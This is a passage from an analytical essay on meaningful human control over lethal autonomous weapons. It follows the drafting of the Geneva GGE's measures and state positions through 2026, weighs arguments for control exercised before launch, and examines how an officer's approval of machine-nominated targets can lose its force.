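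Another reply is that limits protect people even when commanders do not think. The careless commander's weapon can attack only tanks, in one area, for twenty minutes. A rule that required only "meaningful" control would not protect the refugees in this way if the commander's judgment failed. This argument should persuade someone who wants human control mainly because it reduces civilian deaths, and that person may reasonably prefer strict limits to a thoughtful commander whose weapon has none. It will not satisfy those who believe that a person must weigh each decision to kill, because a commander can fill in every box on the form truthfully and the weapon can still kill someone whose death nobody considered.

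## The conditions states have drafted in Geneva

States have also drafted a list of conditions, after first trying to write a ban that depended on defining control. The Geneva expert group on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) had until the end of 2026 to agree by consensus on "a set of elements of an instrument". Its mandate left open the kind of instrument, so the elements might end up in a treaty or a political declaration, or might not be used at all. The Chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, kept a "rolling text" of provisional wording and revised it as the talks went on.

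The rolling text's 8 November 2024 version would have prohibited armed forces from using autonomous weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. Applying that ban would have required first settling what such control is. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), dated 18 December, leaves the ban out. It says that context-appropriate human judgement and control "is needed" and lists five measures for achieving it. Reaching Critical Will reports that Article 36 spoke approvingly of this method at an earlier session, pointing out that the text was spelling out what the phrase should cover instead of imposing it as a blanket obligation.

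### "Prohibited", "should" and "must"

Section III of the December draft opens with three prohibitions. States may not use autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, cause unnecessary suffering or cannot otherwise comply with IHL. They may not use any autonomous weapon if nobody can anticipate and limit the effects of an attack as IHL requires in the circumstances. They also may not aim autonomous weapons at civilians or civilian objects. In a January 2026 statement, Human Rights Watch objected that these paragraphs largely repeat existing law. It asked for an explicit ban on systems that inherently lack meaningful human control, and was open to other terms for that control.

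Paragraph 7 uses weaker wording for the measures on human control, which states "should" take. The words "inter alia" mean that the list of measures is not exhaustive. Under paragraph 8, anyone who designs, develops or uses these weapons "must" take the measures into account, so a manufacturer has to consider fitting a timer but may decide against it.

The second prohibition gives these recommendations more force than the word "should" suggests. A commander who releases a weapon over a road without a time limit has only ignored a recommendation, unless nobody can tell what the weapon might hit hours later. In that case, its effects are not limited as IHL requires, and the draft prohibits that use. Following the recommendations is the usual way to comply with the prohibition, but not the only one. For example, a torpedo that can recognise a single class of warship may not need a geographic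 limit in an empty sea.

### Five measures applied to one drone

Suppose an army orders a drone that circles over an area, recognises tracked rocket launchers by their shape and dives on them. A commander wants to use it for twenty minutes over a closed military road.

The draft first asks for a responsible chain of command and control in which a human assesses the legal obligations, particularly the effects of the functions that identify, select and engage targets, with "due regard for ethical considerations". So the commander needs clear authority to release the drone, and someone has to consider beforehand what it might mistake for a launcher. The designer has to supply information for that assessment, such as error rates for bridge-layers and tractors, in terms a lawyer can use. The draft does not specify when the assessment takes place, so a ministry lawyer could make it two years before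 the attack. This is still the firmest of the five measures, because section V repeats part of it with the stronger verb "must", requiring states to ensure individual accountability, including by operating these weapons within a responsible chain of human command and control.

Second, the people responsible for using the weapon should be able to adequately anticipate and control its effects. The draft mentions limits on the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of engagements the weapon can carry out by itself. The designer therefore has to build in four settings that stay in force even when the drone loses contact: target profiles that the crew can switch off one by one, a time limit, a boundary and a maximum number of engagements. The draft gives no figures. The commander has to choose the values and know enough about the road to justify them. Twenty minutes, two kilometres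 and three strikes might be reasonable on a road closed to civilians but reckless on an open one.

The third measure is meant to stop the system from significantly changing its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". The designer can lock the target profile, the area and the time limit before take-off, and require a person to approve any change the drone requests. The commander then has to be reachable, or accept that the drone will carry on under the old settings.

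The difficulty is the word "significantly". If the drone keeps meeting launchers under camouflage netting, its software might gradually lower how closely a vehicle must resemble a launcher before the drone attacks. The order to attack launchers would not have changed, but the drone would now attack vehicles it would have spared an hour earlier. Acheson (2026) reports in *GGE Informal Consultations Show Cautious Optimism and Remaining Concerns* that some observers at a January meeting were uneasy about this wording. Some also wanted the text to require new training and technical support whenever developers update the software, since what a commander knows about last month's version may no longer apply.

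Under the fourth measure, people should be able to deactivate the weapon in a timely manner "and/or" it should carry a mechanism that destroys, deactivates or neutralises it. The "and/or" lets the designer choose between a radio link and a timer. With a link, an officer who sees refugees turn onto the road can stop the drone, provided that somebody is watching and the enemy is not jamming the signal. With only a timer, the officer cannot stop the drone before the time runs out.

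Finally, the draft would confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to "military objects", to make harm to civilians less likely. The designer needs navigation that can locate the boundary without satellite signals, and has to decide what a drone does when it can't determine its position. The commander has to draw the perimeter and find out who is inside it. The second measure also includes a limit on area, but as one of several ways to manage the weapon's effects, while here the draft recommends the limit for every weapon.

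"Military objects" is an odd phrase, because the legal term is "military objectives". The ICRC wants a limit to objectives that are military by nature and cites this clause as an earlier version of that limit, but the December wording does not contain "by nature". It would therefore let an autonomous weapon attack an ordinary truck carrying rockets.

### Predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable

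An earlier rolling text also included a provision for states to make the effects of these weapons "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable" to the people responsible for using them. The December draft left this out. Human Rights Watch wanted it restored, arguing that human control over the use of force is not meaningful without these characteristics.

The December draft covers part of the loss, since effects that a commander can adequately anticipate are more or less predictable, but it covers much less of the rest. For example, the drone might destroy a farmer's tractor. If the commander knew from tests that about one strike in fifty would hit the wrong vehicle, the mistake was anticipated in a statistical sense. Investigators would still need records of what the sensor detected and which settings were active to trace the mistake. They would also need to find out why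 the software mistook the tractor for a launcher to explain it. If they could not, the next commander would not know whether the strike was bad luck or whether the drone would attack every tractor of that make. This is a good reason to want all four words, even for someone who cares only about future attacks and not about blame.

Some delegations replied that the words are not agreed terms in IHL and that states interpret them differently. The complaint is fair, particularly about "explainable". An artillery officer can predict how shells will scatter without being able to explain why a particular shell lands where it does, and the law does not forbid artillery on that ground.

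The words reappeared in the July 2026 draft report, which applied them to the weapon's operation and functioning and included them in the requirements for its whole life cycle. On 3 September the Chair kept the paragraph but added wording on what the concepts mean in this context.

A related duty became weaker on the same day. Article 36 (2025) had identified two major gaps in an earlier draft, one of which was the lack of a clear requirement that users adequately understand a system and its potential effects in the context of use. The December draft partly filled this gap by recommending that states ensure people understand the weapon's capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects, through realistic testing and through training for operators and the chain of command. The Chair then changed the wording to ask only that people can understand these things, because understanding "is difficult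 to ensure". An army could meet the later version by supplying a clear manual, even if its officers did not read it.

### What changed before states adopted the report

UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a second rolling text of 5 June 2026 and draft reports of 7 July and 3 September. In August the Chair circulated separate suggestions to help states find compromises. The group adopted its final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, by consensus on 4 September, after the Chair proposed stopping the clock so that states could finish that evening. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) put the number of countries at 128.

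The most visible change is to the requirement's name, from "context-appropriate human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". Debate about the new order takes up much of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the final week's debate. "Human" described both nouns in the old phrase but may describe only "judgment" in the new one. Pakistan said the new phrase could be read to mean that a machine could control itself. Israel welcomed the change because the old phrase could suggest ongoing human control over the system's operation. Norway called the new order "a major concession" but was willing to consider it if the other paragraphs preserved the substance.

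Britain defended the new order by arguing that what people do is only one part of a broader set of controls that keep a weapon lawful. When software turns the drone back at its boundary, for instance, the drone is being controlled although no person is acting at that moment. Pakistan answered that people draw the boundary, set the time limit and choose the target profile, and that nobody else could. The two countries largely agree on how such a drone works but disagree about what a government might later claim under the text, and Pakistan's worry on that point is reasonable. In Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026), a statement of 1 September, Bonnie Docherty also strongly recommended attaching "human" to both words. The Chair's suggestions partly met the concern by adding that human beings exercise the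 control "directly or indirectly", and Greece accepted the new order for that reason.

The phrase also no longer includes "context-appropriate." The Chair gave context its own paragraph, but states appear to have merged that paragraph with another or dropped it afterward, judging by the paragraph numbers Türkiye cited on the last afternoon.

States were just as divided over whether the measures were duties. The ICRC said that all of them are required, though the details vary from case to case, and that they are already very general because they set no maximum area or time. Canada did not regard them as existing or cumulative obligations. Israel called them practical tools and wanted to add "where appropriate". Bangladesh complained that phrases such as "can limit" turn essential safeguards into options. The Chair's opening line for the list left the question open, which Norway thought "quite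 clever". Pakistan preferred a mandatory version but would accept one that did not make the measures optional.

The list was meant to let states avoid arguing about what "control" means, and it largely did. But the measures are only said to "include" a limit on duration, and that verb is vague enough that a designer still cannot tell whether a drone without such a limit would fail to meet the conditions.

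Several of the measures also changed:

- The fifth measure, with its perimeter and its restriction to military objects, had disappeared as a separate item by July.
- The Chair's suggestions dropped the number of engagements from the limits.
- The rule on changing mission parameters survived. "Material" replaced vaguer words for the size of the change, and the Chair's suggestions allowed changes that a human executes or authorises.
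- The Chair removed a paragraph under which states "shall refrain" from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL.

Norway, Nigeria and the ICRC, among others, wanted the number of engagements restored to the text. Norway conceded that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covers it, but argued that limiting the number of strikes before someone has to reauthorise the weapon is very practical. A rough calculation supports this. If one in fifty of the vehicles that the drone attacks is not a launcher, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one mistake in three strikes is about 6 per cent. If a swarm of such drones makes fifty strikes over the same road in the same twenty minutes, the chance is about 64 per cent (1 − 0.98⁵⁰), even though the limits on time and area are the same. In practice, the mistakes are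 probably not independent, because whatever made one drone attack a tractor may make the others do the same. That makes a limit on strikes more useful, since someone can inspect the first three wrecks before allowing a fourth strike.

Israel wanted the text to forbid only those changes to mission parameters that would violate IHL. It argued that updates can be lawful without a person's involvement at the time if they stay within limits fixed beforehand. Israel's wording would let a weapon's own software change the parameters, and people would discover whether a change was lawful only after a strike. Türkiye accepted the adopted paragraph on the understanding that a weapon may still act autonomously within parameters that a human has authorised, for example to navigate or protect itself.

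In another United Nations transcript, the Chair explained why the manufacturing paragraph was removed. Some delegations rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might weaken obligations that states already have. Austria and Brazil regretted the removal. The paragraph also drew criticism because it let states keep unlawful weapons for training and developing countermeasures. As Acheson notes, the Chair had borrowed this exception from the treaty that bans cluster munitions, but one participant objected that the paragraph left out that treaty's reporting and transparency duties.

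Even the remaining "musts" bind less than they appear to. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated for the record just before the adoption that they reflect existing obligations and apply to each state only so far as that state already has them. It added that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no legal standard beyond IHL. Austria told a preparatory meeting the following week that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. Human Rights Watch wrote in *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) that the report did not fully reflect the progress states had made but was still a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

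### Where the weapon begins and ends

What each measure covers depends on what the report counts as a lethal autonomous weapon system. Paragraph 25 includes weapons and technological components "operating together" if the combination can find, choose and attack a target, with loss of life, while no human operator intervenes. A commander can set a timer on a drone, but it is harder to say where to put one in a network of components.

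The December draft had described a "functionally integrated" combination. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari argues that the change matters. Under the old wording, a component counted only if the weapon needed it to function. A military weather station that sends data to a missile battery would not have counted, because the battery can fire without the data. The Chair said that the new wording means the same, but Sari doubts it, because components can operate together much more loosely. In a network of sensors, software and launchers, one node may find a target, another confirm it and a third attack it, and these roles can pass to different nodes from one strike to the next. It may therefore not be possible to tell in advance which components make up the weapon.

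For example, software at a headquarters might search drone video for rocket launchers. On Monday it sends a list to an officer, who decides what to attack, so it is a decision-support system. On Tuesday the enemy cuts off the officer's post and the network sends the coordinates straight to a missile battery, which makes the software part of an autonomous weapon system. Since the definition depends on what components are capable of, one could argue that the software was already part of a weapon on Monday. Sari points out that such assets might then need a legal review as weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, and that it is unclear whether states intended this.

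The measures also become harder to apply. If the crew switches off one battery, the network may pass the target to another. A limit of three strikes per battery allows thirty strikes across ten batteries. The limits should probably apply to the whole operation instead of each piece of equipment, so that the network may strike three times within an area before someone has to authorise more. The December draft's phrase "scale of the operation" suggests this approach, but an engineer would still have to make ten batteries keep a shared count while the enemy jams their radios.

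The Chair settled two other questions about scope before the adoption. A system falls under the definition because of what it can do, regardless of its main function or what its designers intended. A ship's gun that can fire by itself would seem to count even on days when the crew approves each shot. The Chair also distinguished a category of targets from a group that people have picked out. The definition applies if a commander orders a drone to attack launchers as a class and it finds them for itself. It doesn't apply if missiles only divide up a particular formation of launchers that the commander has identified, because people have then determined the targets. Amoroso and Tamburrini had drawn almost the same line between a salvo at one column of tanks and a missile that searches for any tank.

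### The Review Conference of November 2026

The group's report recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements and decide by consensus how to continue the work. Supporters of a treaty wanted a mandate to negotiate one. By the Stop Killer Robots campaign's own counts, the number of states ready to begin negotiations on the basis of the rolling text rose from 42 in September 2025 (Stop Killer Robots, 2025) to over 70 the following August (Stop Killer Robots, 2026). During the conference, the campaign counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, a looser test than it had used for the earlier counts.

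The convention works by consensus, so states could not decide the matter by majority. Jurist reports that the United States, Russia and other major military powers blocked a mandate for a treaty. The conference instead gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draw up an international instrument on lethal autonomous weapon systems. States will decide only at the end of that period whether it becomes a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

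Both the Swiss foreign ministry and Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the new mandate a "significant step forward". Stop Killer Robots called it a diluted mandate that delays a ban on weapons aimed at people. The Swiss have a point, since the old mandate was for elements of a possible instrument and the new one is for the instrument itself. But a government that opposes binding rules can take part for two years, weaken the wording in the hope of consensus and still refuse a protocol in 2028. The new mandate also leaves open whether the measures will be duties, whether the instrument will forbid autonomous attacks on people, and whether it will limit targets to objectives that are military by nature.

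The United States favoured voluntary norms, although its own directive sets design requirements for its forces. Russia raised procedural objections and argued that existing international humanitarian law already governs autonomous technology. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention* records Russia's earlier statement, at the September preparatory meeting, that autonomous weapons could significantly reduce harm in war. Russia called human control important but wanted each state to choose its own forms and methods. Israel also considers existing law sufficient, and Türkiye does not want the group's work to become a step towards a treaty.

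This position is stronger than campaigners sometimes admit. The law already forbids indiscriminate attacks with any weapon, and a rule based on the weaknesses of today's sensors might one day stop armies from using technology that spares civilians. But Russia gave no evidence for its claim about reduced harm, and if each state chooses its own methods of control, a government can claim that any arrangement qualifies.

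Most governments at the conference held that states wrote the laws of war without automated targeting in mind. A Reuters report in ThePrint describes a related concern about accountability, since the law binds states and individuals, not machines. Austria argued in September that binding rules would bring legal clarity and prevent a "myriad of national approaches and interpretations". It also warned that more discussion without a clear aim would not settle what the group had failed to settle in its last week.

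Supporters say that existing law is not enough, yet the ICRC defends the measures as following from existing law and reflecting what armed forces already do. These claims are consistent if the existing duty is general and the measures are specific. The duty to take feasible precautions may well require a time limit for the drone over the road, but a commander who omits the limit can argue about what was feasible, and a written rule would leave less room for that argument. States accepted this reasoning for landmines when they required fencing and monitoring.

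The opponents have a similar difficulty. If the measures only restate existing law, a government that already obeys it would give up little by accepting them in a treaty. If they go further, as Israel and Türkiye evidently feared when they asked for qualifications, then existing law does not yet require all of them, and the opponents have to explain which ones they do not want to be bound by.

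## Whether decisions made before an attack count as control

Most of the measures in the GGE on LAWS's *CCW GGE LAWS Rolling Text* (2025) depend on choices that people make before they launch a weapon. A commander draws the boundary, sets the timer and chooses the target profile, and after that the weapon may be out of reach. This is prior control, which people exercise through planning and by fixing limits and target parameters before they activate a weapon. Control at the moment of attack is stricter, because it requires a person who considers the target as it is then and can still approve or stop the strike. If prior control is enough, a weapon that nobody can recall may still be under meaningful human control. Otherwise, the text's limits on area and duration make such a weapon less dangerous but do not bring it under control.

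### Wood's argument

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, defends prior control for "off-the-loop" weapons, which nobody can guide or override after launch. The argument has five premises:

1. Machines do not decide anything. They carry out processes that people set up.
2. People can control a tool without watching it and without controlling everything that results from using it.
3. Limits on the weapon and the mission, fixed in advance, rule out many unwanted results.
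4. Target parameters rule out many more.
5. A competent user, who knows the weapon's weaknesses, can foresee the remaining results well enough to answer for them.

Wood concludes that such a weapon extends its user's will, much as a grenade does, and that the user remains responsible for what it hits.

The premise that machines do not make decisions does not show that a person decided to hit a particular vehicle. Few critics think that a missile is a moral agent. They worry that perhaps nobody made the decision.

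Wood supports the premise about tools with everyday examples. In one, a thermostat keeps an office at 72 degrees Fahrenheit while its owner works. A visiting colleague has a medical condition and may fall ill in a cold room. The thermostat does not respond to this reason for more heat, but Wood holds that the owner still controls it and has simply forgotten a duty to the colleague. This directly challenges Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, whose tracking condition requires a system to respond to such reasons. Wood replies that the law has never required a weapon to do so. Wood's account drops tracking but keeps something close to tracing, since each strike leads back to a responsible person who understands the weapon.

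The premises about limits and parameters are more practical. A drone carrying one grenade cannot bring down a large building, and one with a range of five miles cannot attack a city fifty miles away. Wood also describes an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers, so its user should keep it away from building sites and farmland, or release it at night, when farmers are probably indoors and tanks may still be moving. The user can also require several sensors to agree, raise the score required for an attack, or program the weapon never to strike objects with certain markings. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, the user might have to switch off the vibration sensor, which makes the weapon useful again but removes a check.

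According to Wood, control depends on the "policy loop", in which people write the rules that the weapon follows, rather than the "firing loop", in which the weapon applies them. Wood takes these terms from Sean Welsh. Requiring a person's involvement in every individual attack would amount to an undeclared ban. It would outlaw existing missile defences, and possibly also ordinary munitions that scatter several warheads over an area.

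Wood concedes that the argument assumes users who are trying to obey the law, excludes weapons that go on learning in the field, and requires narrow limits on area and time. Wood also accepts that the further a target is from the point of release, in distance or time, the more precautions the user is likely to need, and says that the argument is not a case for using such weapons.

Wood says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air has meaningful control over the gun and is using it with criminal negligence. This is in tension with Wood's claim elsewhere that a weapon is under control if its user can reasonably foresee what it will do and knows how to narrow the possible results, since the person firing into the air cannot foresee where the bullets will land. If that person has meaningful control, the requirement excludes almost nothing. Foresight is a much better standard, and under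 it the dispute is largely about how much a commander can know in advance.

### How much a pilot decides

Existing practice gives prior control some support. In *Autonomous weapons* (2018), an ICRC blog post that does not state the organisation's position, Ekelhof describes an F-16 pilot's night strike on a military compound, an example Umbrello later used. The pilot never sees the compound, gathers intelligence about it or works through the legal questions, and has to trust the staff, the aircraft's computer and the bombs' guidance. Because the staff have validated the target and expect little civilian harm, the pilot may not have to ask permission before releasing the bombs. On a dynamic mission, which is planned at short notice, a pilot may not even know the type of target.

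Ekelhof uses the term "distributed control" to describe how people in different phases of the targeting cycle each make part of the decision, so whether the pilot alone has meaningful control may be the wrong question. There is also some evidence that the earlier phases affect who gets hurt. Ekelhof cites research on American drone operations in Pakistan and Afghanistan, which found that reducing civilian casualties depended on the whole process, including planning and training, not only on the aircraft.

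This example is good evidence that not every lawful strike today ends with a well-informed person weighing the facts at the trigger. Critics who demand that of autonomous weapons are asking for more than armed forces ask of many pilots. But the staff had chosen the compound itself, and they knew what it was, where it was and what stood next to it. Their work shows that prior control can be enough when people have already selected the target. It is much weaker evidence that prior control is enough for a weapon that receives only a description of its target.

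Lena Trabucco, writing for West Point's Modern War Institute, looks for control even earlier, in a weapon's design. In a fictional example, a drone detects enemy forces in a vehicle in a remote area, predicts that they will enter a residential area in fifteen seconds, and requests permission to strike. With one second left, while the operator is still thinking, the drone fires and kills six noncombatants. Trabucco asks about the developers who built the system and the planner who allowed it to strike in remote areas, rather than whether the operator had control, which is the focus of public discussion in the example.

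The right people to ask are whoever let the drone treat an unanswered request as permission and whoever decided where "remote" ended. A vehicle travelling towards the houses at 60 kilometres an hour is about 17 metres away one second before it reaches them. If the six people were in the nearest house, a rule against firing within 100 metres of the houses might have saved them. If they were in the vehicle, the drone or the people relying on it had misidentified the target, and a wider margin would have made no difference.

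Trabucco divides a weapon's life into design and development, operational planning, and tactical planning and engagement. Each stage offers different opportunities for control, and the last is less dependable than it looks. A supervisor may be unable to keep up with a fast system, or may stop paying attention to one that waits for hours. An operator might also respond differently to "95 per cent enemy" than to a display that stresses the 5 per cent chance of a mistake. Trabucco wisely does not claim that the stages together add up to meaningful control, because careful designers and careful planners can each assume that the other group has dealt with requests to the operator that go unanswered.

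### Commanding a machine

Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, want to replace "control" with "command". Their model is mission command, an approach most Western armed forces say they follow. A commander explains the purpose, limits and acceptable risk of a mission, and subordinates work out how to carry it out. Hepworth and colleagues would give machines a similar role. They argue that close supervision slows a force down and depends on communication links that an enemy will try to disrupt. An earlier version of the term, which they credit to Devitt, is closer to prior control. It relies on well-bounded instructions written in advance, like those patients leave about their future medical care.

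In one example, enemy fire badly wounds a soldier and no aircraft can safely come. The commander puts the soldier on an uncrewed ground vehicle, chooses one of three routes to the hospital, and tells the vehicle to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7 per cent. The vehicle's message does not get through. The vehicle takes the detour anyway, in line with the commander's aim of saving the soldier's life, and the commander approves the detour while it is under way.

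Most commanders would be glad of that vehicle, but it went beyond its limit to achieve its purpose, and Wood's account depends on limits that hold. A commander might instead order a drone to destroy rocket launchers inside a boundary. The drone might then lose contact, detect a launcher 200 metres outside the boundary and attack it because the mission's purpose was to destroy launchers. If a family was sheltering there, the commander's later approval would not help them. Hepworth and colleagues name the intent to harm as one of the things that set military robots apart, but they illustrate their proposal with a rescue.

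They also accept that mutual trust, a principle of mission command, does not apply to machines, and they answer "yes and no" on whether commander's intent does. A commander could partly address this by stating which limits are flexible and which are fixed. For a weapon, the boundary, the time limit and the target profile would have to be fixed. This would again be prior control, with the weapon given some freedom over its route.

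### What can change after launch

The simplest objection to prior control is that a decision that was right at launch may be wrong by the time the weapon hits. Ekelhof, whose work supports prior control, gives the example of a hospital that insurgents use as a command centre. A week later, the insurgents have left and local people have moved back in, so staff have to keep checking targets after they approve them. In September 2026, the Geneva group debated whether people can "determine" the circumstances of an engagement beforehand. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate said that a state can determine only the intended or expected circumstances, because the weather may change and the enemy may act.

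Wood replies that circumstances can change even while a bullet is in the air. This is true, but the chance of a change depends heavily on how much time passes. Suppose that refugees come down a certain road at random, on average once every ten hours. The chance that a group arrives is less than 0.1 per cent during a shell's 30-second flight, about 10 per cent during a one-hour search, and about 91 per cent during a day-long search (1 − e^(−24/10)). Wood's comparison therefore works for weapons that arrive quickly, but it gets weaker the longer a weapon searches.

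An attack can also become disproportionate after someone has approved it. Human Rights Watch told the Geneva group in May 2025 that people should exercise control "at the time of attack, not long before", because they have to decide whether the civilian harm from a specific attack would be excessive. That decision weighs the expected harm against the expected military advantage, and either can change. For example, a commander may want a radar destroyed so that aircraft can fly past it at noon. If headquarters cancels the flight at half past eleven, destroying the radar brings less advantage, and harm that was acceptable at eleven may now be excessive even though the expected harm is the same.

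A defender of prior control can answer that commanders may judge a whole operation at once. Wood points out that an "attack" in law can be a larger effort made up of several strikes. But an advance judgment can reasonably replace a later one only if it would be the same for every strike the weapon's limits allow, as well as for the operation as a whole. That may be true in an empty desert, but in a district with one village, a commander who approves the average strike has not judged whether a strike beside the village school would be acceptable.

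The last objection is that wanting to destroy whatever fits a description is different from wanting to destroy a particular vehicle, whose crew may be climbing out to surrender. Wood imagines a soldier who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in grid square D-14 and releases a weapon that can do it. Wood says every vehicle it hits is hit as a result of the soldier's will, but the soldier knows only the target profile, not whom the weapon will strike. Peys (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the distance between the human decision and its results, and the feeling of responsibility, among the ethical challenges of these weapons. Artillery crews also fire at people they cannot identify, so the objection does not defeat prior control by itself. But prior control then depends on how well the description picks out legitimate targets, and "armoured vehicle" does this far better than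 "person with a rifle".

### The Chair's questions

States took up the same dispute in 2025. The Chair of the Geneva group put three questions to them at the March session and again at an online meeting on 28 May:

- Does complying with IHL always require direct control or oversight while a weapon selects and engages targets?
- Can people in some situations exercise judgement and control more indirectly, for instance before the weapon selects a target by itself?
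- Which facts about the context should determine how much control is necessary, and when?

*Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS* (Varella, 2025) records that Australia, Brazil, France and Germany all said in May that compliance does not always require direct control. Germany expected people to exercise control mostly before a weapon selects its target. France wanted people to define the mission's time, area and objectives, but also wanted operators to monitor the weapon's reliability and, in some situations, to be able to deactivate it. Russia listed limits on targets, time and area as alternatives to direct control. The ICRC asked for control over the weapon's effects, through a combination of prohibitions and restrictions, rather than direct physical control at all times.

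Austria held that people always need control, during both development and engagement. It also corrected the questions by pointing out that indirect control differs in quality from direct control and does not have to come earlier. For example, a supervisor has indirect control during an attack if they can shrink the weapon's boundary in flight but cannot choose its targets.

Human Rights Watch agreed that absolute control is unnecessary but found the words "direct" and "indirect" hard to use without definitions. The Chair's background paper seemed to treat an off switch as direct control and pre-set parameters as indirect. As Human Rights Watch pointed out, a switch is little use if the operator has no time to use it, and the value of parameters depends on how far ahead someone set them.

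Ireland gave the most usable answer on how control should depend on context. It suggested that weapons in places with few civilians, such as the open sea, might need less direct control than weapons in towns. It also said people should exercise more judgment where targets are harder to tell apart, including where someone may be wounded or surrendering. Mexico added that people should be able to intervene when the situation has changed.

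In March, the United States had shifted the argument to results, saying that autonomous functions can make weapons more precise and save civilians, and that states should not favour "the dumb weapons of the past", according to Varella (2025) in *Disarmament is Always the Smartest Choice*. Varella, who writes for a disarmament organisation, replied that governments had also promised precision from drones, which have caused thousands of civilian casualties. Those casualties are a reason to ask for evidence about each weapon, but they do not show that a guided weapon is worse than the unguided one it replaces. The American argument is about accuracy, and an accurate weapon can still carry out a decision that is out of date.

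### Three attacks

A warship fires a missile at an enemy destroyer 100 kilometres away, which a patrol aircraft has just identified. At 300 metres per second, the missile arrives in about five and a half minutes. Prior control is enough here on almost any view, because an officer has chosen this ship, knows what it is and can weigh the expected harm before launch, and five minutes is hardly "long before" the strike. In the September 2026 debate, Israel argued that when people have determined the specific target, they have made the critical judgment. Norway would exclude such a weapon from the draft definition only if people had also determined the circumstances of the engagement.

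Norway's condition matters because the destroyer is moving. At 30 knots it can travel about five kilometres during the missile's flight, so the missile may have to search when it arrives. If a ferry of similar size is nearby and the missile cannot tell the two apart, the officer has in effect attacked whichever ship the missile finds first. The same is true if the aircraft's report is two hours old, because the destroyer could be more than 100 kilometres from the reported position by then. The officer could restore control with a better sensor, or with a link that sends the missile the ship's new position.

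In the next case, a loitering munition searches an area for radars for one hour. The commander knows that it attacks only one type of military air-defence radar, which it identifies by its signal, but does not know how many there are or where they are. Wood's conditions can be met if the area is narrow and the commander understands the sensor. Human Rights Watch would probably object that nobody judges the specific attack. This objection is fairly weak in an empty desert, where a strike anywhere in the area, at any time during the hour, would be equally unlikely to harm civilians.

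A village inside the boundary would change this verdict, because the enemy can park a radar beside a clinic there, and may do so deliberately. The commander would then have to exclude the village and a wide margin around it, or use a munition that sends back pictures and waits for approval. The verdict would also change if a civilian airport's radar gave off similar signals, or if the mission were cancelled and nobody could recall the munition. A shorter search reduces these risks but does not remove them, because a radar may already be beside the clinic when the search begins.

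The last munition searches a town for armed people for a day. Its profile fits a soldier, a police officer, a shopkeeper guarding a shop and a wounded fighter still holding a rifle. A single proportionality judgment made at dawn cannot cover both an empty street and a crowded market. Wood's own conditions rule out this use, because the weapon cannot distinguish lawful targets from other people and neither the area nor the time is narrow. It is less clear whether the commander lacks control or has it and abuses it. If meaningful control requires foresight, the commander lacks it, but the example of the gun fired into the air implies that the commander has control and is using it criminally. The answer affects what a treaty should say, because a rule that required only control in the second sense would not forbid the attack.

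Shortening the period from a day to ten minutes would not change the verdict, because a police officer carries a weapon all day and a soldier can surrender in seconds. Evacuating the town would protect most civilians but not soldiers who surrender. The verdict changes if a person looks at each individual before the munition strikes and has the time and information to stop the strike. It also changes if the commander replaces the description with a target that people have identified, such as a mortar firing from a known courtyard, and the munition arrives within a minute or two.

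Human Rights Watch doubts that armed forces would keep a weapon meant for the desert out of towns. Supporters of cluster munitions often said they would be safe to use against tanks in a desert, but states that owned them later used them repeatedly in cities. Wood sets this risk aside by assuming that users act in good faith. Treaty drafters cannot assume this so easily, particularly if a munition that targets radars can be made to target people with only new software and a new target profile.

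## Whether approving a machine's recommendation is control

Software at L3 on Sharkey's scale nominates targets, and a person must approve each strike. That person is supposed to consider the target as it is now, which would remove the main difficulty with decisions made in advance. But the approval adds control only if the person would refuse a bad nomination, and evidence from recent wars and decades of experiments suggests that people often would not.

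### How an approval can lose its force

Suppose an officer has fifteen seconds to decide whether to approve a strike on a truck, based on a red box around it on a screen and a score of 91 per cent. The officer has the formal authority to reject the strike, but may have very little influence over which trucks the army hits.

Software picked this truck from perhaps a thousand vehicles that the drone filmed that day. The officer never considers the others, and so cannot notice a launcher that the software missed. The software also gathered the stills and earlier sightings on the screen, so an officer who wants to check the nomination has little evidence beyond the material that produced it.

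Refusing is also harder than accepting. Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) point out in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem* that an officer who wrongly overrides the system will probably take the blame personally, while one who accepts a bad nomination can blame the system. They also draw on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's work on quick judgments, in which people tend to build the best story they can from the information in front of them, neglect what is missing, and keep their later estimates close to the first figure they saw. The officer's screen shows the 91 per cent but not the film of a family loading furniture, so the officer will tend to stay close to that figure and not consider what the film would show.

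Approval rates do not show whether officers are scrutinizing a machine's recommendations. An officer who accepts 98 of 100 nominations may be careful and have excellent software, or may be inattentive, whatever the software's quality. Exercises that test commanders with missions they should refuse could also distinguish between these officers, if the army added nominations it knew were bad to the queue without warning.

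### Gospel and Lavender

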